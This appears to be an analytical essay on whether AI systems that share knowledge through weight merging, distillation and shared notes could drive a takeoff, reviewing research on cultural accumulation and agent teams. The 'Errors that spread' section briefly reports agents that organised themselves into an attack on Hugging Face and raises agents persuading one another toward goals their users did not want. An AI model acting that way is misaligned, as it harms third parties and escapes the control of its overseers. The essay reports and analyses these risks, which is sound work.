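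Their strongest evidence is a count of earlier studies. Eight had tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, such as the risk of running out of food, and only two found that population size mattered. Neither of those two accounted for specialisation, which could produce the same pattern because large societies can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who get better because they practise more.

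Henrich and his co-authors reply that the model does not require everyone to copy the best performer. In the formula, a smaller p slows the change but does not alter the threshold, and the effect disappears only if p is exactly zero, which field studies suggest it is not. The Aka of central Africa say they learned most skills from their parents, but young men learn elephant hunting from great hunters. Henrich and his co-authors also argue that the negative studies miscounted N, because N is the number of people who exchange knowledge, and a small band that trades with its neighbours may belong to a very large network.

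With this reply, the theory survives but becomes hard to test. If a census is a poor measure of N, it is also a poor measure in the 40 societies where the prediction succeeded. Oceania is a better test because islands are easier to treat as separate groups, but it provides only ten cases. The dispute does not affect most of Henrich's case, since Vaesen and colleagues deny that population size explains past changes in technology but do not deny that people inherit most of what they know.

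### Groups in the laboratory

The biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether larger groups are better at preserving skills. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to draw a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more in a computer game if drawn well. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that over 15 rounds, each player could see the others' scores and spend 40 seconds studying how one of them had built a tool. The groups of 8 and 16 were the most likely to end with at least one accurate arrowhead and one accurate net. Small groups more often gave up on the net and lost the ability to make it.

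Part of that advantage may come from larger groups having more chances to succeed. If every student had a 10% chance of drawing a good net and nobody learned from anyone else, a pair would produce at least one good net 19% of the time and a group of 16 would do so 81% of the time. *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups did worse.

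Other experiments also gave conflicting results. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one in which people who could learn a difficult task, such as tying complex knots, from five predecessors made much more progress over successive generations than people who could learn from only one. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people who made paper planes improved over the generations only when they saw one earlier plane, not two or four. The extra examples may have overloaded their memory, which would be much less of a problem for an AI.

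Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, count five experiments from four research teams in which larger groups had an advantage, but call the field evidence mixed. They also report that too much contact can slow innovation. In one experiment, people could refine a technology or combine technologies that had developed separately. Highly connected groups innovated more slowly than less connected ones because they settled on similar solutions and had fewer different ideas to combine.

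### If accumulation has a threshold

People who expect an AI takeoff often point out that a fairly small biological change seems to have had enormous effects. Human brains are only about three times the size of other great apes' brains, yet no other ape has built cities. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that chimpanzees have good general and social skills but very poor cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching, and that knowledge began to build up once our ancestors had enough of these cultural skills. If so, AI systems that share knowledge much better than people do might take off in the same way.

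Suppose that each generation keeps some share of the knowledge it inherits, and adds discoveries worth 10% of that inheritance.

| Share of knowledge kept | Change per generation | Knowledge after 100 generations, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | −5% | 0.006 |
| 90% | none | 1 |
| 95% | +5% | 132 |
| 100% | +10% | about 13,800 |

A modest improvement in learning, from keeping 85% to keeping 95%, turns steady loss into growth, so the threshold is a plausible explanation of the human case. But a species can cross it only once. Perfect retention, which AI systems come close to when they copy weights, raises growth from 5% to 10% per generation. That makes a huge difference over 100 generations, but it only speeds up growth that people already have.

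AI could progress much faster than this only if each generation discovered more or took less time. Human generations are long partly because every child starts from nothing, and an AI can skip that by copying the weights. But if discoveries depend on experiments that take months, a shorter generation will also make fewer discoveries. The threshold argument therefore holds only if progress today is limited by passing knowledge on rather than by finding it.

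Henrich's formula gives a similar answer for large numbers of copies. If copying is perfect, α is zero and the minimum group size disappears. With β still at 1, the gain per generation is 7.5 for 1,000 learners and 14.4 for a million, so multiplying the number of learners by a thousand only about doubles the speed. β depends on the learners getting different results, so it is zero for copies that all do the same thing, and the formula then gives no progress. Hinton's identical copies would therefore have to explore different things between rounds of sharing.

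AI may also have a threshold still ahead, where some simple change would suddenly let systems build on their own work. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* includes the reply that such changes probably existed for chimpanzees, but that what matters is whether AI developers would fail to find theirs. Evolution favours whatever helps an animal reproduce, and being good at absorbing culture helps little when there is hardly any culture to absorb. Developers deliberately look for abilities that make AI more useful, so they should find most of the easy ones early. However, looking for an ability doesn't guarantee finding it soon. Developers were still seeking continual learning in 2025, and human history is no guide to whether it will arrive complete or in parts.

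### What evolution could not pass on

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the jump in human abilities had a cause that AI development lacks. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical event in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow across many fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often cite human evolution as a precedent.

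Pope compares evolution, which adjusts a species' genes slightly once per generation, with brains, which learn constantly. In most species, he says, everything a brain learns is lost at death. If a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution takes to make one. Culture would then need to preserve only one ten-thousandth of that learning to advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. On this account, the jump did not require a sudden improvement in the brain, because it came from culture beginning to preserve a little of what brains were already learning.

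The figure of 100,000 is very rough because it depends on treating a second of ordinary life as worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection. But the conclusion that culture is far faster than genetic change would hold even if the figure were far off.

Pope argues that AI developers have no such reserve to release, because they do not train millions of small models and delete what each one learned. Developers start each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more compute than the earlier ones that reusing their training would add little. If each model uses ten times as much compute as the last, all the earlier models together used 11% as much as the newest.

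He also doubted that OpenAI used as much compute to tune GPT-4's design and training as it did in the final run. That doubt now seems misplaced, because final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. But even if all the other compute were wasted, it would be about nine times what the final runs used, compared with a factor of around a billion in Pope's account of evolution. And much of it isn't wasted, because researchers learn from their experiments.

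A more serious gap appears after training. An AI agent may spend hours solving a customer's problem and retain nothing afterward, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Continual learning would close this gap. Spending gives a rough idea of how much is being lost. In 2025, Anthropic spent an estimated two-thirds or so as much on inference as on research and development compute. By that measure, the gain from keeping this experience would be large, but again nowhere near billionfold. The experience could be worth more than its cost suggests if it contains lessons from real work that no training set has.

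Pope's historical premise is also open to question. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that his essay is misleading about evolutionary history. Herrmann and colleagues note that some other apes pass on behaviour socially, so not everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If apes had some culture for millions of years without taking off, a way to pass on learning cannot by itself explain the human jump. Something must also have made human culture accumulate, so the explanation again needs a threshold.

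Pope's explanation, if right, removes one reason to expect a jump in AI capability. But he goes too far when he concludes that forecasters should not use evolution as evidence about AI at all, because nobody is certain enough of the explanation to rule out every other lesson from evolution.

### The culture AI already has

Language models learn from a large share of all human writing, so they take in within months knowledge that humanity built up over thousands of years. AI may therefore have already had its cultural jump. If so, progress should be fast until a system knows roughly what people know, and slower afterwards, when it has to make its own discoveries. Davidson's paradigm tax would slow it further, because nobody will have written tutorials on the new discoveries.

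This conclusion depends on AI systems having already extracted most of what the record contains. Others think much of it is still unexploited, which they call a culture overhang. One of two students with the same library can learn far more than the other by being slightly better at telling good ideas from bad and at choosing what to read next, because each good choice improves the later ones. An early language model could process a book about biases in human thinking without checking its own answers for them. A system with better judgement might get far more from the same text.

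Research on groups offers some support. Derex and Mesoudi describe models in which contact between groups with different cultures leads to rapid change, because people can combine ideas that developed separately. Academic specialities are a little like such groups. A thousand specialities form 499,500 pairs. No person could know most of those pairs well, but one AI system can read the literature of every speciality. Most pairs would probably yield nothing useful, and someone would still have to test the promising combinations.

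However, much know-how was never written down, as Reed points out for most kinds of work. In Tonga, a weaving technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition disappeared after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

Even a large overhang need not cause a sudden jump. If systems gradually get better at using what they read, they will also exploit the overhang gradually. The argument for a takeoff also has to assume that this ability arrives all at once. The recent results in mathematics show that AI can go beyond what people have already worked out, but they don't show whether the gain came from old text or from practice on problems with checkable answers.

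### Advantages that no culture had

Yudkowsky doubts that brains or cultures are good models for AI. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he stressed that people have accumulated knowledge for thousands of years without being able to redesign the brains that use it, whereas an AI could improve the program that does its learning. He also takes the difference between chimpanzees and people as a sign that small changes in design can greatly affect ability.

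On this view, people depend on culture partly because individuals are limited. A person learns less easily with age, has to sleep, and eventually dies. Nobody can master more than a few subjects, so a society has to divide its knowledge among specialists, who explain it to each other slowly. An AI could keep all of this knowledge in one system, run faster, and make copies of itself. Human progress would then be weak evidence of what is possible without these limits.

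Removing the limits would still not supply knowledge that nobody has yet. Yudkowsky therefore has to assume that a better design would learn far more from the same experience, and that each improvement would make the next one easier to find. Human history cannot test these assumptions, because no culture has ever redesigned its members' minds and used the improved minds to find the next improvement.

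Pope agrees that people have never been able to change their own architecture, and he thinks a fast takeoff is still possible. It could come from AI systems that do AI research, or from systems that seek out the data they need, for example by running their own biology experiments in rapid cycles. But he expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave our ancestors, because neither process would suddenly make learning orders of magnitude faster. He also expects the gains to be less general, since people became capable in many fields by slowly extending what there was to learn from.

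## How well AI systems pass on what they learn

Cultures build up knowledge faster when learners lose less of what they inherit, so the case for a takeoff through shared learning depends partly on how well AI systems pass knowledge on. They can combine their weights, train on one another's outputs, or read what others have written. Researchers have tested all three methods, with very mixed results.

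### Combining weights

Hinton's averaging loses nothing when identical copies share what they learn after every small step. Copies that spend weeks on different jobs are harder to combine because their weights drift apart in the meantime. Developers call combining such copies model merging, and the simplest method averages each weight across the copies.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains when averaging models' weights works. When several copies of one trained model are fine-tuned (trained further on something narrower), they tend to stay in a single region of low error, so a model halfway between two of them also has low error. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and its error is (w − 1)². Copies that end up at 0.8 and 1.2 each have an error of 0.04, while their average, 1, has none. But if the error is (w² − 1)², it is zero at two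 separate points, 1 and −1, and the average of those points, 0, has an error of 1.

Models trained from different starting points usually end up in different low-error regions, partly because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. For example, a tiny network might learn to output a − b using one internal unit that carries a, a second that carries b, and output weights of +1 and −1. Another network might learn the same thing with the units swapped. Averaging their weights gives a network in which both units carry (a + b)/2 and both output weights are zero, so it always outputs 0. A layer of 1,000 units can store the same knowledge in 1000! different orders, a number with more than 2,500 digits.

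Researchers can sometimes repair this by matching each unit in one network with the unit that does the most similar job in the other before averaging the networks. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by considering only models fine-tuned from a common base. It also notes that averaging several saved versions from one training run improves the model.

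Those versions all learned the same task, whereas Patel's AI accountants and consultants would have learned different ones. Merged specialists often keep a large part of what the separate models could do, but lose some of it. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.56 in the accountant and 0.46 in the consultant. The average is 0.51, which preserves neither model's change. A method called task arithmetic adds the changes instead of averaging them, so each change doesn't shrink as the number of specialists grows. But it gives 0.52 here, because changes in opposite directions still partly cancel.

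Merging models of different sizes is even harder because their weights don't line up. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) describes making them fit by either padding the smaller model or cutting down the larger one. Simply averaging the weights can then work surprisingly well under the right conditions. The paper suggests that when averaging fails, the models may be incompatible in a way that more complicated methods can't easily fix.

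Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that two AI systems would in effect store their concepts in different languages. People who have revisited the argument disagree about it. Some think unrelated language models can exchange almost nothing except outputs. Merging models requires a common starting point, which most pairs of large models lack, and companies that change a model's design usually train the new one from scratch. Others point out that engineers have joined existing vision models to existing language models by training a fairly small connection between them, which would be odd if the models' internal representations had nothing in common. They suspect few people have bothered to join two language models because both were trained on much the same text.

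That last explanation would stop applying once agents gathered different experience at work. But for now, weight sharing is mostly a way for one company to combine copies of one model. If an intelligence explosion involved a new network design every few months, new models would have to learn what the old ones knew by some means other than weight sharing.

### Learning from a teacher's outputs

Distillation works between models of different designs because the student doesn't need the teacher's weights. In ordinary training, a language model learns to predict the one token that came next in a piece of text. In distillation, it learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. After "The surgeon washed her", the text may continue with "hands", but a teacher might also give some probability to "instruments", a little to "face" and almost none to "piano".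 The student learns something about all of these words from a single example. A company that can only buy a rival's finished answers gets less information, because the answers show which words the teacher picked but not the probabilities it gave to the alternatives.

The most thorough measurements come from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of text. A teacher's size and the amount of text it was trained on affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

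How much compute distillation saves depends on whether the total includes training the teacher. Running a network takes about two calculations per weight for each token, while training takes about six. The table applies these figures to a student with 1 billion weights that trains on 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 10 billion weights that has trained on 200 billion tokens.

| What the developer pays for | Calculations | Relative to the student's training |
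|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 0.6 × 10^21 | 1 |
| That, and running the teacher over the same text | 2.6 × 10^21 | 4.3 |
| All that, and training the teacher | 14.6 × 10^21 | 24 |
| Cost per student if 100 students share the teacher's stored outputs | 0.74 × 10^21 | 1.2 |

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if a teacher already exists or will have other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does at least as well. A developer who wants only one good model, and would have to train the teacher too, always does better to train that model directly.

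A student can surpass its teacher, as some did in the experiments, which included teachers smaller than their students. One likely reason is that a capable student averages out its teacher's random errors, as Hinton's digit network did with wrong labels. But the scaling law of Busbridge and colleagues implies that a student of unlimited size, trained on unlimited text, would end up with exactly its teacher's loss. Imitation alone therefore doesn't make each student in a series much better than the one before.

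A student model improves as its teacher gets stronger, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the teacher's predictions can become too hard for the student to imitate, and the student's results get worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It would limit how much a very strong model could pass directly to a small one. It would be less of a problem for Patel's central model, which could be at least as large as the agents it learned from.

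### Why followers stay close behind

Developers with much less compute than the leaders often match them after a fairly short delay. According to Transformer, smaller companies can in effect multiply their compute severalfold by training on the outputs of larger models, and Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this illicitly. The allegation doesn't cover how much this helped them.

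A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every seven months, which is close to the usual estimates. A company whose training run used a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 23 months to catch up through better methods alone. If it catches up in six, better methods account for only a 1.8-fold saving. Distillation or unusually good data could explain the remaining 5.5-fold, or the follower's model may look closer to the leader's on tests than it is in real use.

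The follower also needs fewer experiments, because it can skip many of the failures if it knows which approach succeeded elsewhere. It can learn this from a published paper or a new employee, without distillation.

A short lag therefore shows that knowledge takes much less compute to copy than to produce. It doesn't show that compute matters little, because a student benefits from all the compute that went into its teacher. Copying also doesn't help the leading company, which has no better model to learn from. According to the results of Busbridge and colleagues, if that company trained a larger teacher solely to distil it, it would have done better to use that compute to train the model it wanted directly.

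The leading system can still improve as AlphaGo Zero did, by training on the results of its own long searches. Distillation then helps to make the best system better, but it only stores the new knowledge that the search produces, and the search uses a lot of compute.

### Agents that share notes

Text also works between systems of any design and takes effect without training. Agents use it as notes, shared logs and skill libraries, which are collections of instructions or short programs that worked before. The best recent experiments test shared logs. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents the same task and a shared workspace, with no manager and no assigned roles. The agents posted what they had tried, how well it scored and how to reproduce it. The researchers told the agents to start with different approaches and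 to adopt another agent's only if it was clearly better. They then compared each team's result with the best result from agents that worked alone.

| Task | Agents working alone | Team that shared notes |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar puzzle games solved, three agents | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games solved, five agents | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing shapes into a small rectangle, best score in three hours | 0.883 | 0.945 |
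| Smallest accurate program for reading digits, four agents | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

The previous best score for the packing task was 0.894, and the best digit program written by a person was 2,461 bytes. It took 33 independent agents to solve as many games as a team of five. The team used almost twice as many tokens as five independent agents, so comparing it with five agents somewhat overstates its advantage. But the 33 agents used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team.

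The packing task shows how agents can pass on an idea as text. Early methods placed each piece as low as possible and stalled at a score of around 0.80, because they left gaps that no later piece could fill. One agent sent a message proposing to place each piece where it touched as many others as possible, but its program was too slow to be much use. A second agent rebuilt the method from the message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. A third then also counted contact with the walls of the box. The best single agent had also tried maximising contact, but made much less progress with it in the same time.

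Sharing slows agents down at first. Independent agents led until each agent had produced roughly 400,000 tokens, because the teams first spent effort on coordination. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's budget of moves among five teammates on two of the games, the team did worse than a single agent with the whole budget. But one agent with five times the normal budget did far worse than five teammates with a normal budget each. Teams had already done well on these games, which may therefore not be typical. The team of five solved only four of the 25 games even once, and most of the gain in the table comes from those four.

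Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found a similar benefit when they compared teams with the same number of independent agents working for the same time. The agents spent 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or turning a mathematical proof into computer-checkable form. On one machine-learning task, a team of ten with a shared forum scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1. Teams outscored the best independent agent on eight of the 12 tasks.

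Other researchers have found no such benefit. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with divided roles and a single agent both succeeded on 73.9% of tasks in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text form, even when the team had two to three times the compute. The teams in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) beat a solo agent at programming, but some of them took more than three times as long, and the teams gained most on easy tasks, whereas Park and colleagues found that teams gained most on hard ones.

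Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies used different tasks. In the experiments where sharing helped most, a program could score every attempt, so agents knew which notes to trust. Park and colleagues tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where agents cannot reliably tell which of two partial solutions is better, and found that a team of two did no better than two independent attempts. Groups also do better when a task can be divided. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports that centrally coordinated agents did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, a group did 70% worse than a single agent.

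Agents also need to know different things to benefit from sharing. *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (2026) compares a group with a single sender when both can transmit the same very small total number of bits. When each member of the group saw a different part of a handwritten digit, the group made about half as many errors as the single sender. On text, the group often did the same as the single sender or worse.

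### What more agents add

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is about 100 years of agent time in total. This might suggest that a million agents could do far more.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and writer, disputes this in an October 2026 review on the blog Noahpinion. He distinguishes speed, or how many problems a group solves in a given time, from the ability to solve harder problems. More agents clearly help with speed. For hard problems, he finds that the clearest evidence from large teams points to returns that are at best logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the one before.

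Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume much higher returns. In one model that Naam cites, doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam accepts that the experiments are few and that the returns may change.

Statistics alone would produce returns like the ones he describes if agents simply make independent attempts and somebody keeps the best. Suppose that the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N attempts is then

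best score = μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N) when N is large.

| Independent attempts | a(N) | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.48 |

The best of a million attempts beats the average attempt by less than twice as much as the best of a hundred does. But the table depends on the quality of attempts following a bell curve. If one attempt in a million contains an idea far better than all the rest, a million attempts gain much more than the table shows. Breakthroughs in mathematics may happen more like this, and a proof needs to be found only once.

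Wang and colleagues use the same formula to explain why the way agents share matters so much. On their machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula gives 81.7 for the best of 100. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. One hundred agents make only ten such teams, but the formula gives 92.1 for the best of them. In the experiments, the teams' advantage was slightly larger than the formula predicts. Across all 12 tasks, teams of ten scored 10% higher than independent agents when each approach used ten agents in total, and 27% higher when each used 100.

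Ten teams of ten agents beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, and a team of 100 also did worse than a team of 64. Agents copied their teammates' best solutions, so everyone on a large team was soon working on the same idea. In one case, six out of eight teammates copied a solution within ten minutes. Derex and Mesoudi describe the same problem in highly connected groups of people. The forum may also have contributed to the drop, because it showed the largest teams only the newest and unread posts, and the researchers ran no more than five teams of each large size.

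A manager does not necessarily help either. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with one agent that assigned the work and collected the reports, the teams did worse than agents working alone on all three tasks described in detail, because workers had to wait for the manager and could not learn from each other. Google's central coordination worked well on financial analysis, probably because its parts hardly depend on one another. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an experiment in which agents competed for work in an auction, and performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to what a group can do unless we also know how it is organised.

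Evidence from AI companies mostly supports Naam. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gained most from going from one agent to ten, and much less from adding more. A group of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, says he has no evidence that the Navier–Stokes problem needed 10,000 agents. He thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and he gives most of the credit to the model and less than a tenth to the use of many agents.

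The best evidence against Naam comes from Park and colleagues. If sharing only saved time, independent agents should eventually reach the same results as teams. But none of the 64 agents that tried one of the puzzle games alone solved it, while teams of five solved it 65% of the time. The advantage also grew with team size, as a team of three matched 13 independent agents and a team of five matched 33. These teams were very small, though, and returns may well diminish beyond five agents.

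Current models may also be worse at teamwork than future ones. Brown says OpenAI's earlier reasoning models seemed to prefer working alone, but the company has begun to train some of its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. Measurements on models without such training could understate what large groups of future models will be able to do.

Even if adding agents only sped up work, the gain could be large. Economists often model a project's speed as proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of workers and λ is 1 if they never get in each other's way. Understanding AI reports Toby Ord's estimate that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for teams of people. A hundred times as many agents would then finish 10 to 25 times as fast, using 4 to 10 times as much compute in total. This return is much better than the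 ones Naam describes because it measures how quickly a group finishes work it can do.

None of these experiments tests accumulated learning as Hinton and Patel mean it. The agents in a team learn from one another during a run, but their weights don't change. Most of what they learned is lost when the run ends, unless somebody saves the notes and gives them to the next run's agents. A hundred agents that each work on a problem for a day are making parallel attempts. If each agent instead started with everything the previous ones had found out, progress could continue long after the gains from parallel attempts had levelled off.

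Single agents seem to accumulate very little even within a run. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's average score on the machine-learning task rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 when it worked for 12 hours instead of six. Adding a second agent helped more there than adding time. Two agents that shared notes for six hours used the same amount of compute as one agent working for 12, and they scored 5.4 points more than one agent did in six.

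### Learning that lasts

In late 2026, AI agents still carry experience from one job to the next mainly as text. The software around the model saves notes, searches them when a new task begins, and gives the model any that look relevant. These systems can store a great deal, and any agent with access can use a note as soon as another has written it. But they often retrieve the wrong notes, and a large organisation's records may be many times longer than the text a model can read at once.

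Notes also miss skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising macrophages in Patel's example. Even long, systematic interviews fail to extract much of what human experts know. Patel's version of continual learning would therefore need to change the model's weights.

Developers could update each agent's weights every night with what it had learned during the day, but they would have to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. With frequent updates, even small losses compound. If each update destroyed 1% of what the model knew before, only 2.6% of the original knowledge would be left after a year of nightly updates. If each update destroyed 0.1%, 69% would remain. Mixing old examples into the new training can reduce the loss, but every update then requires more computation.

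The updates would also need reliable grades for the day's work, and a single user's data might be too little to improve an agent much.

Merging models could help with the shortage of data. A developer could give many users their own copy of a model, let each copy learn, average the weights, and give everyone the result. The copies would start out identical, and frequent merging would keep them from drifting apart. Averaging would still dilute rare lessons, and companies that guard their data would probably refuse to contribute their copy's weights to a model that competitors use.

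As a slower alternative, developers can already collect lessons from deployment and include them in the next model's training. Knowledge then accumulates from one generation to the next, but with a delay of months, and someone has to choose what to include.

### Errors that spread

AI systems that pass on knowledge also pass on mistakes. Suppose 11 agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they answer independently, the majority is right 92% of the time, but if ten of them copy the first, it is right only 70% of the time, even though the vote is unanimous.

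NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment in which each agent saw a small part of a hidden flag and the group had to work out by discussion which country the flag belonged to. Average accuracy rose as groups grew to 16 agents, then fell as they grew further. Larger groups had more information, but they also had more agents who could support a wrong answer, and agents began to confirm each other's mistakes.

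Agents can spread bad aims as well as false beliefs. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and organised themselves into teams without anyone telling them to. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility of agents persuading one another to pursue goals none of their users wanted.

Errors in weights are much harder to find than errors in text, which people can see and delete. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student model can pick up its teacher's biases even if the student's own training text is unbiased. If copies of a model share weights, a wrong lesson that many of them learn in the same way would reach every copy at the next merge.

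Checking contributions before combining them reduces the danger, when a check is available. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents divided up a planning task in which the parts could collide, and a coordinator tested different combinations of their proposals. Accepting the best combination that passed the test cut the team's search time by about 30%, while merging all the proposals without a check didn't help.

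## Whether AI research could speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips

Agents that share what they learn could do AI research and improve the software they run on. If such discoveries could keep AI progress accelerating without new chips, compute would not be the binding constraint. Published estimates disagree on whether this feedback loop is strong enough. Some put it several times too weak, and others put it just above the strength needed.

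### Ideas that get harder to find

A better algorithm, unlike a better chip, is available to every copy of an AI at once. A method that halves the compute each automated researcher needs lets a fixed stock of chips run twice as many of them. But the easiest discoveries come first, leaving harder ones for later. For example, developers have already removed duplicated text from their web data and can't make that gain again.

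Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, models these two forces with a simple example. It starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers halve the compute a researcher needs, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The table compares the results if each further doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, or one and a half times as many.

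| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Papers needed, tripling each time | 2 | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Papers needed, growing by half each time | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Progress neither speeds up nor slows down when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before. If the number of papers needed triples each time, progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If it grows by half, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and in the model infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Physical limits would stop a real explosion at some point.

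Economists summarise this with the return to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research, and extra researchers don't duplicate each other's work, then

time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and about 1.7 in the accelerating case.

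Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. If r is 0.7 and efficiency first doubles in one month, it would rise about 30-fold in a little under a year, before the slowdown became severe.

### The acceleration condition

The toy model starts after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work, so they also have to measure how much research speeds up when AI gets better. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is a product of three elasticities:

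return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

The product measures how much further gain a gain in algorithmic efficiency produces through a feedback loop. A more efficient algorithm makes AI more capable, more capable AI gets more research done, and the research leads to more efficient algorithms. If a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1%, progress accelerates.

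Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale and rises by about 4.5 points when efficiency doubles. With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, so research effort must double with every 4.5-point gain to keep the same pace. This means about 15% more research for each point, compounded continuously.

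The estimate of how much each point adds to productivity comes from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

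Multiplying the three numbers gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. At that value, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and the next doubling takes about a third longer.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from little use to a lot. The most recent points probably added more than the early ones, so the loop may be stronger now than the average suggests.

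The return to research is at least as uncertain, because it depends on how fast efficiency has grown, and published estimates of that growth differ greatly. The table shows the calculation repeated with two of these estimates and everything else unchanged.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han, small training budgets) | 0.4 | 37% |
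| 3-fold (the value Cunningham and colleagues use) | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold (a high estimate covering all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the 10-fold estimate, 9% a point is already more than enough. The finding that the loop is too weak therefore depends heavily on a number that outsiders can't measure well, because companies have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use for training.

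Even if the condition held, the acceleration could be narrow, because the condition covers only the capabilities that help find better algorithms. AI might keep getting better at optimising training code, where a program can check the result, without improving much at work that is harder to check.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A single number for research effort doesn't show whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in that period. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should have responded by using much more compute per employee, so the size of its response measures the elasticity of substitution between the two.

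When research compute is measured directly, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, which means that companies use about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. That would make compute and labor substitutes, so a growing number of automated researchers could sustain progress on a fixed stock of chips if the return to research were high enough.

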